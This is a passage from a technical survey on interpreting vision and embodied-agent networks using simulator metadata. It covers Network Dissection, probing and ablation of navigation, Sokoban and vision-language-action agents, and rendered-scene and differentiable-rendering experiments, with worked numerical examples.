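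The live activation display that Yosinski and colleagues released could also use a simulator's record, for example by showing the depth map or the distance to the target next to the activations. Dwivedi and colleagues' figures come close to this, placing a unit's activation beside the agent's current view and a plot of where the target is.

### Simulator masks in Network Dissection and Net2Vec

Kopf and colleagues describe Network Dissection as limited to datasets with segmentation masks. The method works the same way whether a person or a program drew the masks, and a simulator can easily supply them. *Embodied Referring Expression for Manipulation Question Answering in Interactive Environment* (2022), a paper on agents that answer questions about objects, collected more than 10,000 images from AI2-THOR and generated all labels, positions and masks automatically.

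Converting AI2-THOR's object masks into concept masks takes little work. The simulator supplies one mask per object, so merging the masks of all the chairs in a frame gives a mask for "chair". The resulting range of concepts is narrower than the one Bau and colleagues collected in Broden, because object masks don't cover textures or colours and don't separate the leg of a chair from its seat.

Depth maps contain distances, not yes-or-no labels, so they need one more step. If we cut the distances into ranges, each range becomes a mask. Here is an invented depth map of 16 pixels, with the mask for distances from 1 to 2 m and the mask of a unit:

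```
Depth in metres         1 to 2 m      Unit
4.1  4.0  3.9  3.8      0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0
2.6  1.8  1.7  3.7      0 1 1 0       0 1 1 0
1.6  1.5  1.5  1.6      1 1 1 1       0 1 1 1
0.9  0.8  0.8  0.9      0 0 0 0       0 0 1 0
```

Each mask covers six pixels and the two masks share five, so the IoU is 5/7 ≈ 0.71. The score depends on the choice of ranges. With a range from 0 to 2 m, the concept mask would cover ten pixels, including all six of the unit's, and the IoU would be 0.60.

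The ranges also can't be too wide. Under Network Dissection's original settings, a concept that covers more than an eighth of all pixels can't have a detector, because each unit's mask covers only 0.5% of positions. If every range covered the same area, there would have to be at least nine. Even then, the method would probably miss a unit whose activation rises gradually as surfaces get closer. Correlating the activation map with the depth map would measure such a unit better, and would require only a small change to the method.

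Net2Vec can use the same masks to learn its outlines. Either method could therefore examine the part of an agent that processes the current image, which in Dwivedi and colleagues' agents is a convolutional network. Researchers leave masks and depth unused for this part only out of habit.

### Facts that have no pixels

In the invented time step, "position visited before" is true, but no pixel in the image is more "visited" than any other, so there is no region to outline. Marking the entire frame, as Broden does for scenes such as "kitchen", rarely works for a common fact. If 40% of frames show a place the agent has visited before, a unit whose mask lies entirely within those frames scores at most 0.5/40 ≈ 0.013, below the cut-off of 0.04.

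Some facts that seem to have no place in an image can be mapped to pixels. For example, the position of a reachable point on the floor and the agent's pose together determine where that point appears in the image. A researcher could therefore draw a mask of the reachable floor and use it in Network Dissection. The mask would cover only the floor in view, so it would leave out other facts the simulator records, such as whether the agent could step backwards.

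Net2Vec has a second task that doesn't involve outlines. Fong and Vedaldi also learn to recognise whether an image contains a concept at all, by averaging each channel's activation map and adding up the averages with learned weights:

f(x) = σ(b + Σ_k w_k · mean(A_k))

Here A_k is the activation map of channel k, and b is a learned constant. The labels apply to the whole image, and Fong and Vedaldi state that any dataset with labels for pixels or whole images would work. "Visited before" is a label for a whole image, so this part of Net2Vec works with it without change.

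However, the units would give the classifier little information about facts such as whether the agent has been somewhere before, so the limitation lies in the units rather than in the method. Suppose the agent stands at the same point twice, with the same heading, and nothing in the room has moved. The camera produces the same image both times, and a network without memory produces the same activations. The correct label is "no" the first time and "yes" the second, so any classifier trained on these activations gets exactly one of the two right. It could still do better than chance overall if, for example, the agent passes through the middle of the room more often than its corners, but it would then have learned what the middle of the room looks like, not that the agent has been there before.

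### Optimised images have no world behind them

Yosinski and colleagues call activation maximisation network-centric because it needs only the trained network, whereas dataset-centric methods also need images to run through it. The images that activation maximisation produces have no metadata, because a simulator's record describes the room in which a camera took an image, and these images are optimised rather than taken by a camera.

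Starting the optimisation from a simulator's image instead of noise doesn't help, because the recorded metadata describes only the starting image. Suppose that image shows a bowl 1.2 m away, and the optimisation enlarges the bowl and adds a second one. The depth map still gives 1.2 m and the masks still contain one bowl. Another network could estimate depth or outline objects in the new image, but its outputs would be guesses about what the image resembles, and they could be badly wrong for an image that matches no possible room.

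The generator of Nguyen and colleagues makes the images look more natural but has the same limitation. None of the numbers in its input code is the position of a bowl or the height of a camera. A kitchen image from this generator has no floor plan, so there is no fact about whether an agent could walk to the far end of the kitchen. If a renderer replaces the generator and the program adjusts the positions of objects instead of a code, every image comes from a known scene.

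Some agents receive metadata as part of their input. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) describes a simulated car whose network receives eight successive frames, each with a depth map, a segmentation and a greyscale image. Activation maximisation on this network would produce depth maps as well as images. But the objective doesn't require the depth map to agree with the segmentation, so the segmentation could outline a pedestrian where the depth map shows a flat wall. The paper also reports that the features of such agents were too simple to reconstruct meaningful images from, even with sophisticated regularisers.

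Nguyen and colleagues had good reasons not to rely on real images. One was that these should resemble the images the network was trained on, which may be unknown. This reason does not apply to an agent trained in a simulator, because the simulator can produce as many images of the same kind as needed. Optimised images could still reveal something that none of the simulator's rooms contain.

### One image does not determine a memory

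The greatest obstacle comes from the units that Dwivedi and colleagues studied. Their agents pass each image through a convolutional network and then to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a layer of 512 units with memory. The researchers chose this layer because they wanted to study information that changes as the agent moves, and because some of their agents learned nothing new in the convolutional network.

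The activations that such a layer carries from one step to the next are its hidden state. *DeepBase* (2018), a paper on software for inspecting networks, gives the general form:

h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

The hidden state h_t depends on the current input x_t and, through the previous state, on every earlier input. A unit in this layer has a single activation per time step and no activation map, so its activation cannot be compared with a mask.

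An invented unit shows what happens if one ranks images anyway. At each step, it keeps 90% of its previous activation and adds 1 if the image contains a bowl. The agent looks at a bowl for three steps and then turns to a blank wall:

| Step | Image | Activation | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bowl | 1.00 | 6 |
| 2 | Bowl | 1.90 | 5 |
| 3 | Bowl | 2.71 | 1 |
| 4 | Wall | 2.44 | 2 |
| 5 | Wall | 2.20 | 3 |
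| 6 | Wall | 1.98 | 4 |

Three of the top four images show only the wall, although only bowls raise the unit's activation. Someone who saw this gallery would probably conclude that the unit detects walls. The same image of the wall would produce an activation of 0 in an agent that had never seen a bowl. One could catch the mistake by checking the simulator's log, which contains the steps at which the bowl was in the image.

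Real agents can rely on their memory much more than this. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) studies an agent in mazes of 10 by 10 squares that sees only the 3 by 3 squares around it. Many places in a maze probably look the same to it, so it has to combine what it has seen over time. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), the agents receive no images, only information about their own movement. They still reach about 95% of their goals in unfamiliar buildings, remember around 1,000 steps, and have units that detect collisions. There are no images to rank or optimise for such a unit, but researchers can identify it from a simulator's collision record.

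Activation maximisation can be extended to units with memory. Zhu and Cangelosi note that it works for any network whose gradients one can compute, and this includes recurrent networks. One option is to fix the previous hidden state and optimise only the current image. But a GRU mixes old and new information in proportions that depend on both:

h_t = (1 − z)h_{t−1} + zc

The gate z (a number between 0 and 1) and the new value c both depend on the image and the previous state. If the history keeps z near 0 for every image, no image can change the activation much. The image that activates the unit most could also differ with another history, so each result applies only to the history used to find it.

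The other option is to optimise the whole sequence. *Sequential Interpretability* (2020), a survey of methods for sequential data, describes researchers optimising an input sequence for each class a trained model could output. For an agent, an episode of 500 images at 224 by 224 pixels would contain about 75 million numbers to optimise. Each image would also have to show what the camera would see after the agent's previous action, and the objective doesn't enforce this. Nguyen and colleagues needed to synthesise only single images for a network that classifies actions in videos, because that network processes each frame separately and averages the scores.

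Methods that depend on labels need less adjustment. The formula for Net2Vec's recognition task takes an average, and the average of a single number is the number itself, so the formula applies to a hidden state unchanged and becomes an ordinary linear probe. Network Dissection could count time steps instead of pixels. For example, if a unit exceeds its threshold in 50 of 1,000 steps, the target is in view in 80, and both are true in 40, the IoU is 40/(50 + 80 − 40) ≈ 0.44. The method Dwivedi and colleagues propose also predicts facts from the hidden state, so it is closer to Net2Vec than their introduction suggests, although it uses decision trees instead of a weighted sum.

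In the table, "now" means that a method accepts the record as it is or after a simple conversion into labels. The column for visits and collisions assumes a unit with memory, and the other columns assume a unit that processes the current image.

| Method | Object masks | Depth | Pose and reachability | Visits and collisions | Change required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking images or displaying activations | After a change | After a change | After a change | After a change | Attach the record to each frame |
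| Network Dissection | Now | Now, in ranges | After a change | After a change | Mark the reachable floor in the image; count time steps instead of pixels |
| Net2Vec, outlining | Now | Now, in ranges | After a change | Unusable | Mark the reachable floor in the image |
| Net2Vec, recognising | Now | Now, in ranges | Now, as yes-or-no labels | Now | None |
| Optimising pixels (Yosinski and colleagues) | Unusable | Unusable | Unusable | Unusable | None would suffice |
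| Optimising a generator's code (Nguyen and colleagues) | After a change | After a change | After a change | Unusable | Replace the generator with a renderer |

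## Reading a navigation agent's units with simulator metadata

Dwivedi and colleagues built iSEE (Interpretability System for Embodied Agents) to study units with memory. It uses the simulator's records instead of images that activate the units. iSEE trains a simple model to predict a recorded fact, such as whether the target is visible, from the agent's hidden state, and ranks the units by their contribution to the prediction. The researchers then ablate the top-ranked units and measure how much worse the agent navigates.

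### The agents and the recordings

Each agent learned one of two tasks in AI2-THOR. In object navigation, the agent succeeds if the named object is visible and within 1 m. In point navigation, a sensor reports the distance and direction of the goal at every step.

Each agent's GRU receives the goal and the output of the convolutional network, and the action probabilities are a linear function of the GRU's 512 units. Each task had one agent with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and one with a small convolutional network. As a control, Dwivedi and colleagues paired each of the four agents with an untrained copy whose GRU had random weights. The copies of the ResNet agents kept the ImageNet weights.

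Good agents rarely collide or return to the same place, so their own episodes would contain few examples of either. A person therefore chose paths with deliberate collisions and repeat visits, and all eight networks had to follow them. The 59 episodes in the training rooms gave about 28,000 time steps, and the 42 in the validation rooms gave about 20,000. Using the same paths makes the networks comparable, but the hidden states may differ from those that arise when an agent chooses its own actions.

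### Predicting a fact with boosted trees

A decision tree predicts a number by asking a series of questions, such as "Is unit A's activation above 0?" Gradient-boosted trees are a sum of many such trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors that remain. Here is an invented example that predicts the distance to the target in metres:

| Step | Unit A | Unit B | True distance | Average | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
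|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The first tree subtracts 1 m if unit A is above 0 and adds 1 m otherwise. The second adds or subtracts 0.5 m, depending on whether unit B is above 0.2.

Dwivedi and colleagues trained one such model per fact, using trees up to ten questions deep, and tested it on the validation rooms. They chose trees because a linear probe would miss nonlinear relationships and an efficient algorithm can calculate each unit's exact contribution to a tree's prediction.

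Trees are also unaffected by the scale of a unit's activations. If we divided all of unit A's activations by 10,000, the first tree would split the data the same way and make the same predictions. A unit that hardly varies can therefore be as useful to a tree as one that varies a lot.

### Working out a Shapley value

The contribution of a unit usually depends on which other units the model already has. Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging over every order in which one could add the units. For a unit i among M units,

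φ_i = (1/M!) Σ_R [f(P_i^R ∪ {i}) − f(P_i^R)]

Here R is an ordering of the units, P_i^R is the set of units that come before i in that ordering, and f of a set is the model's expected prediction given only the units in that set.

Suppose that the model predicts whether the target is visible at one time step. Its prediction is 0.5 with no unit, 0.7 with unit 1, 0.6 with unit 2 and 0.9 with both. There are two orders:

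| Order | Added by unit 1 | Added by unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, then unit 2 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Unit 2, then unit 1 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The Shapley values are 0.25 and 0.15. They add up to 0.40, the difference between the prediction with both units and the prediction with neither.

Each Shapley value applies to one time step, so Dwivedi and colleagues rank the units overall by averaging the absolute values over all validation steps. If they averaged the signed values, a unit that adds 0.25 at half the steps and subtracts 0.25 at the other half would appear to contribute nothing.

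A Shapley value explains the tree model's prediction rather than the agent's behaviour. Suppose that units 1 and 2 always have identical activations. The tree model might use only unit 1, and unit 2 would then have a Shapley value of zero even if the agent relied on it. Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) describe this problem for probes in general in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*. They hide a random selection of units from the probe at each training step, so that it learns to use all the units that contain the information.

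### Results for the object-seeking agents

The ResNet agent found its target in 45.8% of episodes, and the agent with the small network in 12.4%. Success weighted by path length (SPL) also accounts for how direct the route was. Each successful episode counts as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, each failure counts as zero, and SPL is the average over all episodes. The ResNet agent had an SPL of 0.23, and the agent with the small network had an SPL of 0.056.

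The trees predicted whether the location two grid steps ahead was reachable. For the ResNet agent, their predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth and an AUC of 0.75 (guessing would give 0.5). Predictions for the other agent and both untrained copies were much worse. The ResNet agent's GRU evidently learned some information about obstacles during training, but a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variance.

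Predictions were best for locations in front of the agent and got worse towards the back. The camera shows what is in front, so much of this information could come from the current image rather than from memory. Predicting visits to earlier positions is a better test of memory, and the ResNet agent did better than the other three networks here too. Distance from the start was only slightly easier to predict from the ResNet agent than from the untrained copies, and collisions were hard to predict from any of the networks.

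Unit 10 contributed most to predicting whether the target was visible. In Dwivedi and colleagues' example, its activation is negative when a bowl is about 3 m away and positive when it is about 1 m away. The unit could be responding to the bowl's visibility or to its closeness. The simulator's "visible" label can't distinguish the two, because by default it is true only for objects within 1.5 m. It would help to compare steps at which the bowl is equally close but either in the image or behind the agent.

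Unit 402 was among the four units that contributed most to predicting whether the way ahead was clear. Its activation was negative when all locations ahead were reachable and positive when none were, so it seems to respond to obstacles.

### Removing the top-ranked units

Dwivedi and colleagues ablated units by fixing each one at its average activation over the training episodes. Ablating ten of the units ranked highest for target visibility reduced the object-seeking agent's SPL sharply, and far more than ablating 50 random units did. Ablating more of the target units also lowered the success rate. These results show that the agent depends on these units, which neither the trees nor the Shapley values could have shown.

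Removing the units for reachability reduced SPL less, and the success rate rose. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the agent may have explored more. This is plausible because the agent fails in more than half its episodes, and a longer search gives it more chances to find the target. They could test this explanation by using the simulator's log to count how many different positions the agent visited before and after the ablation. In any case, the higher success rate shows that a unit can contain accurate information about obstacles without helping the agent succeed.

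They also removed units that weren't relevant to any of the facts the agents had learned:

| Share of irrelevant units removed | Object-seeking: SPL | Object-seeking: success | Point-seeking: SPL | Point-seeking: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.227 | 45.5% | 0.714 | 87.9% |
| 25% | 0.225 | 44.5% | 0.659 | 86.5% |
| 50% | 0.204 | 41.9% | 0.314 | 57.8% |

Removing half of these units cut the point-seeking agent's SPL by more than half. The units must therefore do something that the list of facts doesn't cover, as Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge. A simulator can record many facts, but the researcher still has to decide which ones to test.

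### Misleading results from the point-seeking agents

The point-seeking agents were much more successful, reaching 92.5% of their goals with the ResNet and 87.8% with the small network. Reachability was predictable from their units in every direction, but it was also predictable from the units of the untrained copies. Without this comparison, one would probably have concluded that the agents had learned to map the space around them.

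To find which input the information came from, Dwivedi and colleagues replaced one of the two inputs at a time. When the position sensor produced random noise, reachability was again easier to predict in front of the agent than behind it. Training made no difference for the ResNet agent, whose ImageNet features were already sufficient, but it helped the agent with the small network. When the image was blank and only the position sensor worked, locations behind the agent were the easiest to predict, probably because a change in the distance to the goal means the agent has just moved, so the place it came from must be reachable.

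The agent's distance from its starting point was predictable from the trained agents but not from the untrained copies, which seems to be clearer evidence of learning. However, the activations of some units that contributed most to this prediction hardly varied. In the agent with the small network, unit 311's activation had a variance of 4.9 × 10⁻⁹ (a standard deviation of about 0.00007). Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the changes may be too small to see in their plots, or that the trees combine this unit with others that track the distance to the goal. Since a unit's scale doesn't affect the trees, such a unit could rank highly because of tiny changes that have little effect on the agent. Ablating unit 311 by fixing it at its average would barely change its activation, so it wouldn't reveal much about the unit's role.

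When Dwivedi and colleagues removed the 50 units ranked highest for distance from the start, the agent's success rate fell almost to zero. Six of these units were also among the 50 ranked highest for distance to the goal, and removing only those six caused a drastic drop. The agent failed mainly because it lost information about its goal, so the first result does not show that it needs its distance from the start. Before attributing the effect of an ablation to one fact, researchers should check which other facts the same units help to predict.

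### Collisions and maps in blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used Habitat's records to study agents that navigated to a given point without receiving images. The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear classifier applied to their memory detected with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. The classifier reached 96% using only ten of the memory's 3,072 units.

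Collisions were hard to predict from the sighted agents that Dwivedi and colleagues studied. Those agents had different tasks from the blind agents, but they also had less need for information about collisions, because they could usually see a wall before hitting it. A blind agent can locate a wall only by bumping into it, and it can detect the bump because it has moved less than it should have.

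Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether the agent's memory contained a map. They trained a second network to predict a top-down map of the free floor space from the agent's final hidden state, but only within 2.5 m of the agent's path. The average IoU with the simulator's floor plan was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the hidden state came from an agent with random weights. Some of the accuracy comes from patterns the second network learned about houses in general. For example, if the agent had walked along one wall, the network often added a parallel wall, as in a corridor. But the comparison shows that the trained agent's memory contains more information about the floor plan than the random agent's memory does.

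In another experiment, a second blind agent started with a copy of the first agent's final memory and was trained to make the same journey from the same starting point. The first agent's SPL was 62.9% and the second's was 85.0%. That 22-point gap overstates the benefit of the memory, because a second agent that started with an empty memory scored only 13 points lower than the one with the copy. The copied memory was equally useful for the journey back, which suggests that it contains more than a list of past turns.

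The second agent had learned to use the copied memory, so its success shows that the memory contains useful information, but not that the first agent used it in the same way. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera, and suspect that these agents can solve the task in simpler ways. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* gives more direct evidence that an agent uses such information, because disturbing the most informative directions in its maze-solving agent's hidden state made the agent navigate much worse.

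### Steering a Sokoban agent

Ablation removes information, while steering replaces it with different information and tests whether the agent behaves accordingly. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) steered an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The board is 8 by 8 squares, and each layer of the agent's recurrent network has 32 activations per square.

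Bush and colleagues used the rest of the recorded game to label each square with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, or "never" if that didn't happen. They trained linear probes to predict these labels from the 32 activations for that square. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself, and it predicted the labels much less accurately.

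They then designed puzzles with a short and a long route to the solution. Normally, the agent takes the short one. To make it take the long one, they added a probe's direction w for the desired label to the activations g of selected squares:

g′ = g + w

On the short route, they added the direction for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the direction that leads into it. The table shows how often (in per cent) the agent solved the puzzle by the long route, both with these directions and with directions of similar length from untrained probes.

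| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained directions worked better than the random ones in every layer. The random ones are a necessary control because they also sent the agent along the long route in about 30% of cases. Their success varied, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points for the agent's route. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to divert the agent.

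The 200 versions of each type of puzzle were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) objects that simple, specially made levels mostly don't require long-term planning, and tests its own probes on hard levels. Still, the steering experiment is strong evidence that the agent uses the directions the probes found, at least when choosing between two simple routes.

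### Robots that encode an instruction and don't follow it

More recent studies apply similar tests to vision-language-action models, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on all 33 layers of OpenVLA, one such model. The labels came from the simulator and included whether a bowl was on a plate and whether the robot was holding it. For most layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate.

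Lu and colleagues kept all the steps of an episode on the same side of the split between training and testing, since neighbouring steps are nearly identical. They also excluded labels that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training steps. Even so, an accuracy of 90% can be less impressive than it sounds, because if a label is true in 5% of steps, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time.

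In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) show that an accurate probe isn't enough to establish that a model acts on the information the probe reads. They kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object within the robot's reach. Linear probes could accurately identify the newly named object from the models' activations. But in simulation, the four models moved towards the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and towards the new one in only 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the models gave similar results on a real robot.

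When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, every model succeeded less often at the original task. On one set of tasks, the success rate of the model π0.5 fell from 98.0% to 11.7%. The instruction affected what the robot did, but it rarely determined which object the robot chose. A probe tested only on ordinary episodes, in which the named object is also the usual one, would not have revealed this.

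### Changing the world during an episode

A simulator can also change the world mid-episode, which helps separate facts that normally occur together. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses such changes to study *MolmoBot*, a vision-language-action model trained in simulated houses. The researchers moved the robot's arm and the target object to many positions and trained linear probes to predict these positions from the activations. In houses the probes had not seen, the predictions accounted for 92% of the variance in the gripper's position and 75% of the variance in the target's. The probed part of the model receives only camera images and the instruction, so it must infer both positions from the images.

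Another probe identified whether the gripper was touching the object with 91.3% accuracy. Contact usually happens at the same stage of the task, so the probe could have learned to recognise the stage instead. To test this, the researchers moved the object into the gripper too early or took it away during a grasp. The probe still scored well above chance, which suggests it had learned to detect contact itself.

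A probe for the stage of the task did less well in a similar test. When the researchers froze the arm as it reached for the object, the probe often classified the stage as grasping. The robot's behaviour changed too. The share of commands to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points when they froze the arm during reaching, and fell by 68 points when they froze it while the robot was putting the object down. This is probably because the arm usually stops when the gripper opens or closes, so the model treats a pause as a sign that the next stage has begun.

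The researchers also edited the activations that represent the angle of the robot's wrist. The wrist turned in the opposite direction to the edit, by about a third of a degree for every degree of the edit, as if the model were correcting a wrist that was already at the edited angle. By contrast, edits calculated from the model's output for the gripper directly changed the command to open or close it. Ablating a unit can show that the agent's behaviour depends on it, but not whether the unit represents the state of the world or a command.

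To compare with real robots, the researchers used DROID, a dataset of recorded episodes, and added two other models. Recordings don't include the exact positions of objects, and the objects can't be moved afterward. The researchers could therefore study only four of their seven variables, and had to replace the distance to the target with the distance to the place where the robot eventually grasped it. Across the three models, linear probes accounted for 78% to 92% of the variance in the gripper's position, but only 52% to 69% for the angle of the wrist.

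## Varying and optimising rendered scenes instead of pixels

Simulators are also useful for studying image classifiers, because a classifier accepts a rendered picture like any other. Researchers choose the settings of a scene (its objects, their poses, the camera and the lights), render the picture and record a unit's activation. Because they chose the settings, they know what produced each picture. They can vary the settings systematically and compare the activations, which extends the method of ranking existing pictures by activation. They can also adjust the settings step by step to raise the activation, which is activation maximisation over scene settings instead of pixels.

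### Separating viewpoint from style

Two photographs of chairs usually differ in design, angle and lighting at once, so it is hard to tell which difference changed a unit's activation. Aubry and Russell (2015) separated these causes in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery* by rendering 2,896 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, toilets and beds. Each experiment varied the 3D model, which they call style, and one other factor, such as the object's heading (36 angles) or the light's position (36 positions). They ran the images through three convolutional networks: AlexNet, a network of the same design trained on scenes, and a version of VGG.

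They then split each activation into parts. If v is the viewpoint and s the style,

F(v, s) = m + F_v + F_s + Δ

Here m is the average over all pictures, F_v is what viewpoint v adds on average over the styles, F_s is what style s adds on average over the viewpoints, and Δ is the remainder. An invented unit might have these activations:

| | Armchair | Stool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front view | 9 | 3 | 6 |
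| Side view | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The overall average activation is 4. The front view adds 2 and the armchair adds 2, so the predicted activation for the armchair from the front is 8. The actual activation is 9, which leaves a remainder of 1. Across the four pictures, viewpoint contributes 4 to the variance, style 4 and the remainder 1, for a total of 9, so viewpoint and style each account for 44%. A large remainder would mean that the effect of turning a chair depends on which chair it is.

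Aubry and Russell applied this to whole layers by adding up the variances of all the units, so the units that vary most have the most weight. The table gives the shares for the last pooling layer (pool5) and the last layer before the class scores (fc7). "Viewpoint" averages separate experiments on rotation, position and size. The bottom two rows cover only rotation and come from ETH-80, a set of real photographs of 80 objects from 41 angles each.

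| Network and layer | Viewpoint | Style | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, pool5 | 26.4% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| AlexNet, fc7 | 15.6% | 49.4% | 35.0% |
| Scene network, pool5 | 26.8% | 26.8% | 46.8% |
| Scene network, fc7 | 17.8% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| VGG, pool5 | 21.2% | 26.4% | 52.4% |
| VGG, fc7 | 12.3% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| AlexNet on photographs, pool5 | 35.4% | 21.6% | 43.0% |
| AlexNet on photographs, fc7 | 29.5% | 30.5% | 40.0% |

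In all three networks, viewpoint mattered less and style mattered more in the later layer. The photographs show a weaker version of the same trend. The shares depend on how much each factor varies in the pictures. If the chairs had been nearly identical, the share for style would have been small in every layer. The shares are therefore better for comparing layers on the same pictures than for describing one layer by itself.

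The networks differed more clearly in their response to colour. When the background colour and the style varied together, the background accounted for 35.1% of the variance in the scene network's fc7 layer, but only 14.4% in AlexNet's and 14.3% in VGG's. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour reveals more about the type of scene than about the type of object.

The same idea works for single units. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) records a unit's average activation for every combination of category and viewpoint in a grid, then compares how selective the unit is for category and for viewpoint. A unit that is more selective for category counts as a category unit, and its invariance score is higher when its activation for its preferred category changes less with viewpoint. For example, a unit with an activation of 9 for cars from the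 front and 8 from the side would be more invariant than one with 9 and 2. A gallery of top-activating photographs might look the same for both units if most of the cars in the collection faced the camera.

### Testing classifiers with 3DB and PUG

Later tools, built mostly to find out when a classifier fails, made such experiments easier to set up. In *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), the user chooses objects, backgrounds and the changes to apply, and the program renders the combinations and records the classifier's predictions. For each picture, it can also output a segmentation, a depth map and a map from each pixel to the point on the object's surface that it shows.

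With this last map, they noticed that a ResNet-18 recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they suspected that the classifier partly relied on the contents. They rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and the predicted class was the same for every mixture at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. "Coffee mug" was most likely when the mug contained coffee. This supports their suspicion, but the classifier was already poor at recognising this mug. In simple poses on a white background, it recognised the mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for ImageNet photographs of mugs. Small changes of any kind may easily alter such an uncertain prediction.

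*PUG* (2023) uses a video game engine to produce more realistic pictures. One of its datasets has 88,328 renders of objects from 151 ImageNet classes, and varies one factor at a time. Accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted accuracy on these renders poorly. A vision transformer scored 84.3% on ImageNet but 26.6% when the background varied, while Swin, another type of transformer, scored 83.6% and 42.0%. Across all 11 networks, the two kinds of accuracy had no statistically significant correlation. With so few networks, however, only a correlation above about 0.6 would have been significant, so a moderate one could exist.

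More recent work uses known scene settings to study a model's internal features instead of its answers. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) studies the direction α from which a camera views two objects. A successful probe wouldn't show that the model organises or uses this angle, so the paper sets a stricter test, in which a single linear map must predict from (cos α, sin α) how the features change in scenes not used to fit the map. All eight vision models passed, which means that in each model the viewing direction corresponds to the same plane in feature space across scenes.

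### From the activation back to the camera

To optimise a scene, one needs to know how the activation changes when a setting changes. A differentiable renderer makes this possible because it calculates how each pixel depends on the shape of the objects, their materials, the camera and the lights. Let a be the activation, x_p the value of pixel p and θ one setting of the scene. The chain rule gives

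da/dθ = Σ_p (∂a/∂x_p)(∂x_p/∂θ)

The first factor is the input gradient used for optimising pixels, and the second comes from the renderer. Beresna and Fiume (2026) point out in *Sensitivity as an Arbitrary Output Variable for Differentiable Rendering* that one backward pass gives the derivatives for all settings at once, and that the computation required hardly depends on the number of settings. Their example differentiates the picture's average brightness without maximising anything, but they note that using a neural network's output instead would change only the first factor.

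Suppose a box has two matte white sides that meet at a vertical edge, and the only lamp is attached to the camera. The camera faces the left side directly at θ = 0° and the right side directly at θ = 90°, so the left side's brightness is cos θ and the right side's is sin θ. Pixel L shows the left side, pixel R shows the right side, and the unit's activation is 2L + R.

1. At θ = 60°, the renderer produces L = 0.50 and R = 0.87, so the activation is 1.87.
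2. The input gradient is 2 for L and 1 for R.
3. The renderer's gradient is −sin θ = −0.87 for L and cos θ = 0.50 for R.
4. The chain rule gives 2 × (−0.87) + 1 × 0.50 = −1.23 per radian, so the activation rises if the angle gets smaller.
5. With a step size of 0.2, the angle changes by −0.25 radians, or about −14°.
6. At the new angle of 46°, L is 0.70 and R is 0.72, and the activation is 2.11.

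Repeating these steps leads to an angle of 27° and an activation of 2.24. Optimising the two pixels directly could make both white and raise the activation to 3, but no camera angle produces that picture. Optimising the angle gives a lower activation because it is limited to possible scenes, but the result comes with a known angle, depth map and set of masks, which an image made by optimising pixels lacks.

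Even if one never takes a step, the gradients show which settings matter most in the current scene. Beresna and Fiume recommend multiplying each gradient by the setting's value, because the settings are measured in different units. If the gradient is 0.01 for a lamp with a brightness of 200 and 1.5 for a wall with a reflectivity of 0.4, the products are 2.0 and 0.6, so a 1% change in the lamp's brightness would have a larger effect than a 1% change in the wall's reflectivity. These products ignore interactions between settings.

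### Edges and missing gradients

The pixels in the box example always show the same side. Near the edge between the sides, though, turning the camera makes a pixel switch from one side to the other, and the ordinary gradient misses this switch. Kato, Beker and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Differentiable Rendering*. Most renderers build objects from triangles and select the nearest triangle that covers each pixel. If a white triangle lies in front of a black one, moving a corner of the white triangle slightly leaves the pixel white, so the gradient is zero. An optimiser that follows this gradient won't move the corner, even though moving it further would turn the pixel black.

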